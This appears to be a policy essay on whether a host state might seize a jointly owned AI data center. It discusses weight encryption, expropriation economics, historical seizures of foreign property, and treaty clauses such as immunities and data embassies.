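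American officials have never relied on the locks alone. American troops guard the bombs, which at air bases in Europe are kept in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. In July 2016, during a failed coup in Turkey, the Turkish authorities cut the outside electricity to Incirlik air base, where analysts believed the United States kept about 50 bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The base ran on generators for about a week. The episode showed that a host can cut off a site's power for its own reasons, even when the owner is a powerful ally. It did not test the locks, because nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. In October 2019, after Turkish forces entered northern Syria, newspapers reported that American officials were reviewing plans to remove the bombs.

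The officials' worry matters here because the locks on these weapons are probably much stronger than anything on a commercial AI chip. A lock only delays a host that holds the weapon and has plenty of time, so the owner has to use the delay to recover the weapon or make the host return it. Encrypted weights on a disk are safer than a locked bomb in one respect, because having the disk in a laboratory does not make good encryption any weaker.

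In other respects, bombs are easier to protect. A bomb can stay locked for decades and still serve as a deterrent, but a model is useful only while it is unlocked and running. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied any number of times. And the United States has its own soldiers beside the bombs, whereas a joint center in a neutral state might have only private guards, whom the host's police could order to stand aside.

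The largest difference is that a host that seized 100,000 ordinary AI chips could use them just by installing different software. To get anything out of a locked nuclear bomb, it would have to take the bomb apart, recover the uranium and plutonium, and build a new weapon around them.

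## Estimating whether a host would seize the site

Keys, secure chips and kill switches reduce what a host can get out of a seizure. Whether it would try also depends on what it expects to lose. A host gains by seizing the site when

usable value of what it takes > lost future benefits of hosting + reputational damage + retaliation

The site's usable value to the host depends mostly on how well the owners have protected the weights and chips. It also includes whatever the host gains by denying the owners the site.

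The benefits of hosting include taxes, electricity sales, jobs and any computing time the owners have promised, and they can be large. An essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent reports that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centers than the next six American regions combined, collects ten dollars in tax from the centers for every dollar it spends on services for them. Reputational damage means that lenders and investors charge the host more afterwards or take their business elsewhere. Retaliation is deliberate action against the host by the owners and their allies, from freezing its property abroad to bombing the site.

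### A quiet year and a crisis

A 500 MW site in a small, rich country would cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Chips and networks would account for about $14 billion of that if their share is the same as in the budget of Juijn and colleagues. The remaining numbers in this example are only illustrations.

Suppose a host that seized the site could get a third of the equipment's value, because the chips are used and the supplier has stopped helping. Hosting earns it $400 million a year. After a seizure, lenders charge the host an extra tenth of a percentage point on a public debt of $300 billion, which costs $300 million a year. The host looks ten years ahead and discounts the future at 5 percent a year.

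In the crisis, the host's leaders believe that advanced AI will decide a war. They think the site gives them a one in ten chance of an outcome worth $500 billion to them. They look only three years ahead, so they worry less about lost taxes and higher borrowing costs, but they expect much harsher retaliation.

| Billions of dollars | Quiet year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Chance of a decisive advantage | 0 | 50.0 |
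| Lost benefits of hosting | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| Reputational damage | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Retaliation | −2.0 | −10.0 |
| Net gain from seizing | −2.7 | 42.8 |

In the quiet year the host leaves the site alone. In the crisis, the owners would have to threaten more than $50 billion of retaliation to deter it, which is probably more than they could inflict on a small country without using force. They could instead reduce the chance that the host can use what it takes. With these numbers, the host no longer gains from seizure once it puts that chance below about 1.4 percent. When the stakes are very high, good control of the encryption keys therefore deters seizure better than penalties do, provided the host knows about the controls and believes they work. A host that wrongly thinks its engineers can break the encryption will still seize the site.

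### Why the host's position improves after construction

Before construction, several countries may be competing for the data center, and the owners can walk away from a bad offer. Once they have spent the money, they cannot move the buildings or the grid connection, and the host can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, chiefly with mines and oil fields in mind. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a note to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, applies the same reasoning to AI, pointing out that a software business can move its staff or workloads, while a campus tied to one grid connection, water system and set of permits generally cannot move.

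Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, worked out what kind of agreement can survive this. They assume that no court can enforce a contract against the host, so the contract holds only while both sides gain by keeping it. If the host seizes a year's output, the investor never comes back. The host therefore keeps the agreement as long as

payment this year + α × value of all later payments ≥ everything it could take this year

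Here α is the value today of a payment of 1 due next year. Suppose a site produces 100 a year and the host gets 20. If α is 0.9, the later payments are worth 180 today, so the host compares 200 from keeping the agreement with 100 from seizing the site, and keeps the agreement. If α is 0.7, perhaps because the government expects to lose power soon, the later payments are worth only 47. The total is then 67, so the host seizes the site. With equal payments every year, the host's share has to be at least 1 − α to prevent seizure.

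That calculation assumes that the host cannot run the project alone. Thomas and Worrall note that if it can, the right-hand side, the value of seizing, is larger. If the host in the example could get half the normal output for two more years, seizing would be worth 186, still less than the 200 from not seizing. A third year would raise it to 222, and the host would seize even though it is patient. A data center's chips last several years, so its owners have less protection than a company whose plant stops when its managers leave.

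A known end date also increases the risk of seizure. In the last year, the host has no later payments to lose, so it would seize the site, and an investor who foresees this would not invest. A joint project creates such a date if it plans to close the site after one generation of chips. The owners can avoid this by leaving the end date open and planning to replace the chips.

In Thomas and Worrall's best contract, the investor starts small and builds up, and the host receives most of its payments later, when there is more to seize. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms spread out their investments, even though this was less efficient, so that they would always have something new to offer the host. Imperial Oil split a Canadian tar sands project into six stages after a change in national energy policy. For a joint center, this approach would mean opening a small first campus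 and shipping each new batch of chips only while the host keeps to the agreement.

There are two reasons to doubt how far the theory applies. Some researchers think that in manufacturing, bargaining power may shift towards the foreign company because local suppliers come to depend on it and lobby for it, as happened in the Mexican car industry. Data centers employ few people, so they would probably gain fewer local supporters. The threat never to return may also lack credibility, because both sides could gain from a new deal after a seizure, and the host may count on that.

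### How often governments take foreign property

Thomas and Worrall cite Stephen Kobrin's count of at least 1,535 firms that foreign owners had to give up in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4 percent of the value of foreign-owned business in those countries, or about a quarter of 1 percent a year. In *The New Wave of Nationalization*, Mulder (2026) estimates that developing countries took at least $26 billion of foreign property between 1971 and 1980, equal to 11 percent of the foreign investment there in 1980, or about 1.1 percent a year. Over a five-year chip life, these rates imply a chance of seizure between about 1 and 5 percent. These rates are only a starting point, since they come from poorer countries in a period of decolonization.

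Seizures peaked in 1975, when 28 countries carried out 83, and then nearly stopped. They became more common again in the 1990s. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (Hajzler and Rosborough, 2016) counts 162 seizures in 44 developing countries from 1990 to 2014, almost a quarter of them in Venezuela. Mulder estimates that governments, including those of rich democracies, nationalized between $239 billion and $544 billion of property from 2016 to 2026. But his estimate includes property that governments took over from their own citizens, so it does not show how much riskier foreign ownership has become.

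Hajzler and Rosborough also found that weak legal protection for investors predicted more seizures only where corruption was above average. They think this is because new governments cancel deals that their predecessors made in return for bribes. Guinea's government took over an iron project in 2013 after alleging that its owner had bribed the previous dictator. In Russia, the legislature had never approved a production agreement from the Yeltsin years, and the state later forced Shell to hand over assets by revoking its licenses. Owners of a joint center can reduce this risk with little effort by publishing the terms of their deal and asking the host's parliament to vote on them.

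Natural resources accounted for 44 percent of these seizures and public utilities for 11 percent. Seizures rose and fell roughly with mineral and energy prices. Tomz and Wright (2008) distinguish governments that seize in booms, when there is most to take, from those that seize in hard times out of desperation. Compute is more like oil than like a factory in this respect, because its value could jump within months if AI suddenly improved.

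Political predictors of seizure are less certain. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated an earlier study and doubted that instability predicts seizures, suggesting that economic performance does instead. The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi links oil nationalizations to weak leaders in a book discussed in the review roundtable *Nationalizing Natural Resources*. In *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025) review studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether hard times make seizures more likely. They also report arguments that independent courts and several centers of power restrain leaders, and that armed conflict makes seizures more likely.

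Biglaiser and colleagues studied the reputational term in the inequality, using data on up to 59 developing countries from 1996 to 2016, and found that outright seizures lowered government bond ratings. An earlier study by the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen had found that governments could borrow more cheaply after acting against investors, but she had also counted tax increases and changes in regulation. Biglaiser and colleagues find that such indirect measures harm ratings much less than open seizure does. A host that slowly squeezes a data center through permits, taxes or electricity prices may therefore do very little harm to its credit rating.

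### Five disputes over foreign property

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal Company was the most open of the five. On 26 July 1956, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam, President Nasser nationalized the company by decree and said that the canal's revenue would pay for the dam. Egypt was not a democracy, and no court or parliament could stop him. The company had been due to hand over the canal in 1968, so only 12 years of cooperation were left to lose. Britain and France froze Egyptian funds and then invaded together with Israel, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and in 1958 agreed to compensate the shareholders.

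The other four hosts were stable democracies with independent courts, and none of them simply sent in the police. The closest comparison with a joint data center is Iran's stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France that several countries owned. In the mid-1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and bought an indirect 10 percent share, which entitled it to 10 percent of the output. After the revolution of 1979, the Iranian government cancelled its orders for French reactors and stopped paying Eurodif. French companies claimed compensation, and a French court froze repayment of the loan. France repaid it in stages before the two countries settled in 1991. Iran kept its share but never received any enriched uranium. Iran had broken its side of the bargain first, so France had a commercial grievance as well as a reason to fear an Iranian bomb.

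Venezuela keeps 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. Britain refused to recognize Nicolás Maduro as the winner of the 2018 presidential election, and the Bank would not release the gold to him. The High Court sided with the Bank in 2020, the Court of Appeal overturned that decision, and the Supreme Court blocked the return in 2021, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. British judges follow the government on which foreign leader to recognize, a rule called the "one voice" doctrine, as an analyst explains in Fox News' *UK keeps billions in Venezuelan gold reserves frozen at Bank of England* (2026). The foreign secretary's decision therefore largely settled the case, even though the courts were independent.

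American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, but Britain still did not release Venezuela's gold. Rodríguez asked for it to pay for recovery from two earthquakes and wrote to King Charles, according to *Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026). By August, Caracas was again seeking its return (Euronews, *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn*, 2026). In late October, the government told its foreign ministry and attorney general to press for it (Martinez, *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold*, 2026).

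The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of them, roughly €190 billion, were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia still owns the assets, but since 2024 the EU has sent most of the profit that Euroclear earns on them to Ukraine. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed using the assets themselves to back a large loan. Belgium resisted because it feared that Russia would sue or retaliate and that the other members would not share the cost. In December the EU made the freeze indefinite but borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead of using the assets. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow. Belgium was weighing the same terms as in the inequality, and they counted against using the assets for the loan.

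Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that car manufacturers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself the power to block the company's decisions, saying he feared losing technology and production to China. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put the shares under a trustee's control. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and car makers in several countries ran short. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

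These four governments mostly gained by denying the property to its owner, and only the EU drew an income from it. All four could also cite a law. A democratic host is therefore less likely to raid the site, but it may still freeze the property if one of the owners becomes an adversary. Iran, for example, was a welcome partner when it bought into Eurodif but no longer was five years later. Silicon Continent argues that the main problem inside the EU is sharing revenue, because members have no real national security concerns about one another. The four cases do not contradict this, since every owner was from outside the EU.

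Delay also does much more harm to the owners of a data center than to the owners of a gold reserve. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, values the gold at roughly $4 billion, about twice the court's figure from 2022. At Epoch AI's rate of doubling every seven months, a site that held the record for computing capacity when a court froze it would have about one thirty-fifth of the new record three years later. The owners could win the case and still lose nearly all of the site's value. According to Quinn Emanuel, arbitration under investment treaties also usually ends in an award of money, and seldom in an order to undo what the state did.

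### When the government that signed is not the one that decides

A coup can replace a patient government with one that has made no commitment to the owners. Thomas and Worrall list Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72 among the seizures that followed a change of regime, although Chile's new government had won an election. If the owners put the chance of a coup at 1 percent a year, the chance over five years is nearly 5 percent, and no payment schedule reduces it. A new regime may also gain support by cancelling its predecessor's agreements.

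A change of regime in one of the owners can also leave rival groups claiming to represent it. In the Venezuelan case, two groups claimed to speak for the same central bank, and the host's government chose between them. If this happened to one of MacAskill's nine founders, somebody would have to decide which group could use that founder's key share. The founders could agree in advance on a rule for this, so that the host does not decide alone.

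An occupying army has still less to lose by seizing the site, because it is already at war. Early in the Second World War, Belgium's central bank entrusted almost 200 tonnes of gold to the Bank of France, which shipped it to West Africa. After France's defeat in 1940, the Vichy government handed the gold to Germany, and France later had to compensate Belgium. The French officials who accepted the gold probably meant to return it, but other people were in charge when Germany demanded it. Unlike gold, a model's weights could be protected from an occupier by holding shares of the decryption key in other countries.

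An ally may also press the host to act. John Bolton, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that the British Foreign Office agreed to a US request to block the transfer of the gold, according to Antena 3's *Capturarea lui Maduro ridică o întrebare de miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian. Court documents in the Nexperia case showed that US officials had told the Dutch that the company would probably need a new chief executive to escape US export restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting because of US pressure.

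Owners should therefore ask which countries the host depends on, though an ally's influence has limits. After Maduro's capture, the United States was willing to work with Rodríguez, but Britain still refused to recognize her government. Once Britain had frozen Venezuela's gold, it had its own reasons to keep it frozen, and the change in American policy was not enough to get it released.

### Would the host lose the site's value by taking it?

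Some people think a host would never seize a data center, since the machines are worth little without foreign chips and staff. Companies have long relied on this idea. Thomas and Worrall mention that a firm can discourage seizure by using technology that is hard to run without outside help, or by spreading its activities over several countries.

Nexperia supports the argument, because its Dutch headquarters and Chinese plant needed each other and both suffered within weeks. Suez is evidence against it. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal left in September 1956, and many Europeans expected traffic to stop, but Egypt kept the ships moving with the remaining pilots and new recruits. Running a large training job is harder than piloting a ship, but seized chips would keep working without new deliveries, as the banned H100s in China have.

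The argument makes little difference in the worked example. If the host could get nothing for the equipment, its loss from seizing the site in a quiet year would grow from $2.7 billion to $7.4 billion, but it would have left the site alone anyway. In the crisis it would still gain $38.1 billion, because its leaders want the machines for a few months and do not mind if they are obsolete in three years. The argument would change the crisis result only if the host could not use the site even for those months. With worthless equipment, the host would still gain from seizing the site unless it put its chance of a decisive advantage below about 2.4 percent. A license that expires within a week might lower its estimate that far if the weights stay encrypted, but a shortage of spare parts would not.

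The threat to stop supplying chips also works only while the host still expects to receive them. In 1963, the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalizing oil companies' property. Because it had already lost the aid, Sri Lanka went on to take nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities. In a crisis, suppliers might stop shipping chips to the host as a precaution. The host would then have less to lose by seizing the chips already on its territory.

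## Writing the host agreement: immunities and data embassies

Authorities in Britain, Belgium, France and the Netherlands all used ordinary legal powers to keep foreign owners from their property. A host agreement, which is a treaty between the host state and the organization that owns a site, can remove those powers in advance. It forbids the host's police, ministers and judges from interfering with the site, but it cannot physically keep them out.

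The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations has 162 parties. Governments have often used it as a model when inviting a new organization to set up its headquarters, according to the Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). The 1946 convention covers only the UN, so the owners of an AI center would need their own treaty, which could borrow its wording.

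### What the UN's convention protects

The *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* begins by giving the UN legal personality, which lets it sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. With the same status, the organization running an AI center could own all the chips, so no founder would have chips of its own at the site for the host to freeze. Finnveden's scheme of separately owned chips would give up this protection, because the host could freeze one founder's chips after a quarrel, as the EU froze Russia's reserves.

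UN premises are inviolable, so host officials may not enter without the UN's consent. No authority may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate UN property. This ban covers acts of parliament as well as decisions by ministers and judges, and applies wherever the property is and whoever holds it. A UN-owned chip would stay protected on a truck or in a repair shop. But the ban covers only what the organization owns, so an AI center that used someone else's chips, as Anthropic does at Colossus 2, would have to rely on the protection of the building.

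Under the convention, whose text appears in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's official gazette, the UN's archives and all documents it owns or holds are also inviolable. The drafters presumably had paper in mind, and a host could argue that a file of model weights is a product rather than a document, so the owners should define weights, code, training data and key shares as archives. The host would then break the treaty by ordering anyone to hand over the weights, including a company that stored a backup elsewhere in the country.

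Immunity from legal process means the host's courts cannot hear a claim against the organization unless the organization agrees. An Amsterdam court could suspend Nexperia's chief executive because Nexperia is an ordinary company with no such immunity. Bostrom's proposed company would be just as exposed to the host's courts unless the host granted it immunity.

In the United States, a 1945 law gives immunity to international organizations that the president designates. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that this is only the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover commercial activity. A center that sold access to its model would be engaging in commercial activity, so its owners would need a treaty that grants broader immunity.

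An organization can waive its immunity in a particular case, but only expressly. Under the UN's text, even a waiver does not let a court seize property to enforce a judgment. This could make an AI center harder to finance, because a bank that lent billions of dollars for chips would want the right to repossess them. The founders could pay from their own budgets, or put the chips in a separate company that could pledge them as collateral but would not have the organization's immunity.

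The UN Secretary-General decides whether to waive a staff member's immunity. An AI center's host country could pressure a director who lives there, so a waiver should probably require a vote of the founders.

Ordinary UN officials have immunity only for what they say and do in their official work. Experts on UN missions are also immune from arrest or detention, as the International Court of Justice explains in its advisory opinion *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025). Engineers who can unlock the machines should have the same protection as these experts, since a host could learn a great deal from them during a week in custody.

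All these privileges exist to protect the organization's work. The International Court of Justice held that a UN agency's schools and clinics count as UN premises if the services they provide are part of the agency's mandate, and that nobody may use immunity to protect activities outside the organization's purposes. If a treaty described an AI center's purpose as scientific research, and the center later sold services to companies or did work for a defense ministry, the host could claim that the immunity no longer applied. The owners therefore need to write the center's real uses into the treaty, including ones the host may dislike.

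### From a breach to a remedy

Under Section 30 of the convention, a dispute between the UN and a member state over the convention goes to the World Court for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. The UN cannot sue the state, because only states can be parties to a case there. The Secretary-General cannot request the opinion, so the General Assembly or another authorized body has to. In the case about Israel, the Assembly asked on 19 December 2024 and the court answered on 22 October 2025, 307 days later, while the illustrative training run on 100,000 seized H100s took 165 days.

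A joint center could use arbitration, in which both sides agree to obey a panel they help choose. Three Baker Botts lawyers, writing for Bloomberg Law about government data centers abroad, recommend it as binding and well tested. Under the rules of the arbitration institute in Stockholm, an emergency arbitrator should decide on temporary measures within five days. Five days is soon enough to matter in a long training run, but far too late if the host is adapting a stolen model.

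Arbitrators cannot enforce their own awards. If the host ignores an award, the owners can ask courts in other countries to seize the host's property there, but most government property abroad is immune from seizure.

The host's own courts can be more useful than international ones. In 1987 the American Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York, which the UN regarded as protected by the 1947 headquarters agreement. The World Court advised in April 1988 that the United States had to arbitrate the dispute, but the government declined. Two months later a federal judge ruled that Congress had not clearly meant to override the agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

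If Congress had been explicit, the judge would have had to follow the newer law. In the Netherlands, the constitution gives binding treaty rules priority over statutes. The Baker Botts lawyers point out that some constitutions do not let courts apply treaties directly. They advise making sure the agreement has effect in the host's law before moving any data, and owners of an AI center should do the same before shipping chips.

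### UN premises in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had its Jerusalem headquarters in a compound in Sheikh Jarrah, East Jerusalem. Israel considers all of Jerusalem part of its territory, while the UN and most countries regard the east as occupied. Israel alleged that some of the agency's staff took part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. UNRWA dismissed several employees but said Israel had not provided evidence for all its allegations. On 28 October 2024 the Israeli parliament passed two laws against the agency's operations, and UNRWA left the compound early in 2025.

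In its opinion that October, the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to one that Israel had to respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's. It also found that the immunities continue during armed conflict. The UN decides whether a building is still its premises, and states may set that decision aside only for "the most compelling reasons". Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025).

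In December 2025 Israel seized UNRWA's offices (The New Arab, *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to ICJ over UNRWA actions*). Its parliament also banned the supply of electricity and water to UNRWA properties and allowed the state to reclaim land from the agency's East Jerusalem compounds (News Ghana, *Israel Demolishes UNRWA Headquarters in East Jerusalem After Legislative Ban*). On 8 January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to Israel's prime minister that he might refer the country to the World Court (Nichols, 2026). At about seven in the morning on 20 January, Israeli forces entered the compound, made the security guards leave and brought in bulldozers (The Independent, *Israel demolishes buildings in UN Palestinian agency’s compound*). By May, Israel had decided to put military facilities there, which Guterres condemned (UN Geneva, 2026).

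On 25 August, Israeli forces took over a second UNRWA site, the training center at Qalandia. By Guterres's count, it was their fifth unauthorized entry since May. *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Guterres sent another letter, this time citing Section 30. In early September he had still not started the procedure, according to Sada El-Balad's *جوتيريس يهدد "إسرائيل" باللجوء لمحكمة العدل الدولية*.

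Israel gave legal reasons at each step, and drafters can learn from them. The foreign ministry said the Sheikh Jarrah compound had no immunity because the state owned the land and UNRWA had stopped working there. The Straits Times' *Israel demolishes buildings in UN Palestinian agency’s East Jerusalem compound* reports that the city had earlier raided the compound over 11 million shekels in property tax, which UNRWA denied owing. At Qalandia, Israel said UNRWA had no property rights because the Jewish National Fund had owned the plot since 1937, according to JNS's *Israel dismisses Guterres's criticism regarding takeover of Jerusalem UNRWA compound*. UNRWA says Jordan made the land available in 1952.

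The owners of an AI center should address these arguments in advance by recording who owns the land, listing the taxes that do not apply, and making the immunity last after the work stops.

Unlike UNRWA, an AI center in a neutral state would be there at the host's invitation and on undisputed territory. But a host whose territory is undisputed also has more rights. The court noted that the UN's presence inside Israel depends on Israel's consent, and that only Israel's status as an occupying power kept it from deciding alone in the occupied territory. An ordinary host can end its consent, subject to whatever notice the treaty requires.

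### UN property and staff in Yemen

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north. On 29 January 2026 they entered at least six unstaffed UN offices in Sanaa and removed most of the telecommunications equipment and several vehicles. The UN had imported the equipment with the necessary permissions, according to AP's *The UN says Yemen’s Houthis removed its assets, equipment in latest restrictions* (2026). The Houthis had also refused to let UN humanitarian flights land in Sanaa for more than a month.

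Worse, the Houthis were then holding 73 UN employees, the same number that Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026) gives for June. In late October they returned the body of Mohammad el Shami, whom they had reportedly detained in June 2024. He was the second UN employee to die in their custody, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). The Houthis have accused UN staff of spying, which the UN denies.

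The UN responded mainly by protesting and withdrawing. It suspended its work in Saada province after the Houthis detained eight more employees (TRT World's *UN halts operations in Houthi strongholds of Yemen after staff detentions*). In September 2025 it moved its coordinator's base to Aden, where the recognized government sits. Two Security Council resolutions called for the staff's release, according to Okaz's *الأمم المتحدة*. Not all of the staff have been freed, and in September 2026 the Houthis seized a shared UN compound in the port of Mokha after the staff there had left (Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha*, 2026).

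The Houthis are not Yemen's recognized government, and nobody would choose them as hosts, but they resemble a regime that takes over a host country in a coup. Countries around the world host UN offices without raiding them, so these cases are evidence of how bad a breach can get rather than how often one happens. The 162 countries that are party to the UN's treaty do not send soldiers to reverse a breach. The nine founders of an AI center might be more willing to use force, but they could not assume the treaty would lead them to do so.

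### Two shared supercomputers in Bologna

The host agreements for CERN, the IAEA and the Bank for International Settlements protect laboratories, uranium and gold, respectively. Two shared computers in Bologna, Italy, are more like an AI data center. They are on the same technology campus but have different legal arrangements.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an organization of European states based in Reading, England, needed a larger building for its computers. Its member states chose Italy's offer, and the organization signed a host agreement with the Italian government in June 2017. Italy provided the building, while the center chooses its own supplier and runs the machines. Much of its staff stayed in Reading, beyond the reach of the Italian authorities.

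The move was also an orderly exit from Britain. The center kept its computers in Reading running until the ones in Bologna took over the forecasts in October 2022, more than five years after the signing. If the owners of an AI center took that long to move, the record for computing capacity at a single site would grow several hundredfold in the meantime at its present pace.

The other machine, Leonardo, belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, an EU body based in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with member states. Cineca, a consortium of Italian universities and research institutes, runs it under a hosting agreement. The EU and the participating countries divide the computing time according to what they paid. Cineca's staff work inside every day, so the owner cannot protect the machine by locking them out and relies instead on audits and on security duties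 in the contract.

The joint undertaking's rules are clearer about what happens at the end. After several years, the owner can sell or dismantle the machine, or transfer it to the hosting organization, which pays its remaining value. Joint owners of an AI center could copy this for buildings and cooling equipment, but they would be unlikely to want to leave the newest chips with a host they distrusted.

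Disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice, which could fine a member state that defied it. The EU's protocol on immunities also requires the court's permission before any authority takes legal measures against EU property. Owners in the EU would therefore have stronger legal remedies than most arbitrators can offer. They would lose that advantage if some founders were outside the EU, as seven of MacAskill's nine are. Neither computer has been tested by a host that wanted its contents, because Italy has little reason to seize weather forecasts and academic calculations.

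### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, in a foreign country that the host has agreed to treat under the owner's law. The Baker Botts lawyers warn in Bloomberg Law that the treaties on diplomats cover traditional missions and were not designed for data centers, so relying on them alone is risky. A government that wants a data embassy needs a separate treaty that makes the rooms inviolable, treats the data as state archives, and protects the equipment and software licenses from the host's courts.

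Estonia made the best-known agreement of this kind with Luxembourg in June 2017. It wanted its government to keep working if an attack or invasion cut off its own computers, so it placed copies of ten important databases, including the population and land registers, in a data center that the Luxembourg government owns. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

Estonia risks much less than the owners of an AI center would. It keeps the originals at home, so it would lose only a backup if Luxembourg shut the rooms down, and it can leave that backup encrypted until an emergency. The equipment occupies a small part of someone else's building, and the data has little value to Luxembourg. The agreement is good evidence that a small, rich state will grant inviolability to a foreign computer room, but poor evidence of what that state would do with a site worth $19 billion.

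Bahrain instead used a domestic law, its 2018 decree on cloud services for foreign customers. If the Bahraini government has listed a customer's country, the data that customer stores in Bahrain falls under that country's law and the jurisdiction of its courts. This guards against Bahraini court orders to disclose the data. But the decree covers data rather than chips, and Bahrain can amend it on its own.

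Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until the middle of May. It described three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would serve one foreign government under an agreement with the kingdom.
- An extended hub would belong to an operator working under a foreign country's law, also with an agreement between the governments.
- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider store customers' data under a foreign country's law, with Saudi courts helping to enforce foreign orders.

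The first two come closer to what a joint AI center needs, because a treaty would back them. But the draft assumes one foreign government per hub, while a jointly held center would have several, which might later disagree about whose law applied. The governments could avoid that dispute by having their joint organization sign the treaty and by writing the center's own rules into it. An owner also cannot enforce a consultation draft, so the founders would need an enacted law and a signed treaty before shipping anything.

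For every version, the Baker Botts article predicts that the host will insist that the facility serve its stated purpose of hosting data and information systems. Training a new model may go beyond that purpose, so an owner who copied a data embassy's wording could break the agreement as soon as training began. The article also notes that American sanctions and export controls apply whatever the host has promised. If one founder came under sanctions, American suppliers might have to stop servicing the whole center.

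### Clauses for a jointly held AI site

The list below covers the main clauses that a host agreement for an AI center would need, with what each can and cannot stop.

| Clause | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: officials come in only with the owners' consent | Searches, inspections and bailiffs under ordinary law | A government that decides to break in |
| Power and network: the host guarantees supply | A utility or city council that cuts the line over a dispute | A real shortage, sabotage or a deliberate cut by the government |
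| Requisition law: the treaty exempts the site from named emergency laws | A minister who reaches for an old statute | A new law that openly overrides the treaty, or an occupying army |
| Staff visas: the host admits staff from every founder and does not arrest them | A slow squeeze through permits | Detention, or pressure on the families of local staff |
| Export of chips: the owners may remove their machines at any time | Customs officers who hold the machines at the border | A closed airport, or American controls on moving the chips to a third country |
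| Arbitration: a panel outside the host country decides disputes | Years of argument in the host's courts | Anything the host finishes before the panel rules |
| Orderly exit: immunity continues until the owners have left | A claim that the site lost its protection when work stopped | A seizure during the move |

The entry clause must cover fires, since a large site holds large amounts of batteries and diesel. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lets a host assume consent to enter in a fire or similar disaster, and the same rule here would give a dishonest host an excuse to enter. The owners could keep their own fire crew and have an officer on duty at all times to let the host's firefighters in.

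The 1947 agreement on the UN headquarters in New York is a useful model for power supply. If an interruption threatens, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. A small country might be unable to keep such a promise to an AI center. A site with 500 MW of computing equipment would draw 600 to 700 MW with cooling, close to Luxembourg's average consumption. In a winter shortage, the government would have to choose between the center and its people's homes, and the owners should assume it would choose the homes. Backup generators and a second grid connection would help more than stronger wording in the agreement.

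The requisition clause should name the laws it covers, such as the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 or the American Defense Production Act, and the host's legislature should amend those laws to match before the first chips arrive. A judge can then block a seizure by a minister without having to interpret a treaty. The amendments don't stop the legislature from passing new laws, as the Israeli parliament did against UNRWA. The clause therefore protects the center best in a country whose constitution puts treaties above statutes.

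Even democratic hosts do not always honor visa promises. In August 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, before the UN General Assembly in New York, although the UN headquarters agreement obliges it to let delegates in. Abbas was able to speak by video, but replacing a failed server requires someone on site, so each founder should have some trained staff who already live there.

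The UN's convention on privileges and immunities exempts the organization from restrictions on importing and exporting articles for its official use. The same wording in an AI center's host agreement would bind the host country but not the United States, whose export rules also apply when advanced chips are moved from one foreign country to another. The owners should ask the US government for advance permission to move the chips to a few named countries.

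Removing the chips would also require a dozen or more flights in the largest ordinary cargo planes, since an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and 100,000 chips would come to roughly 1,600 tonnes. A host could keep the chips without physically seizing them by closing its airspace to those flights, as the Houthis did to the UN's aid flights.

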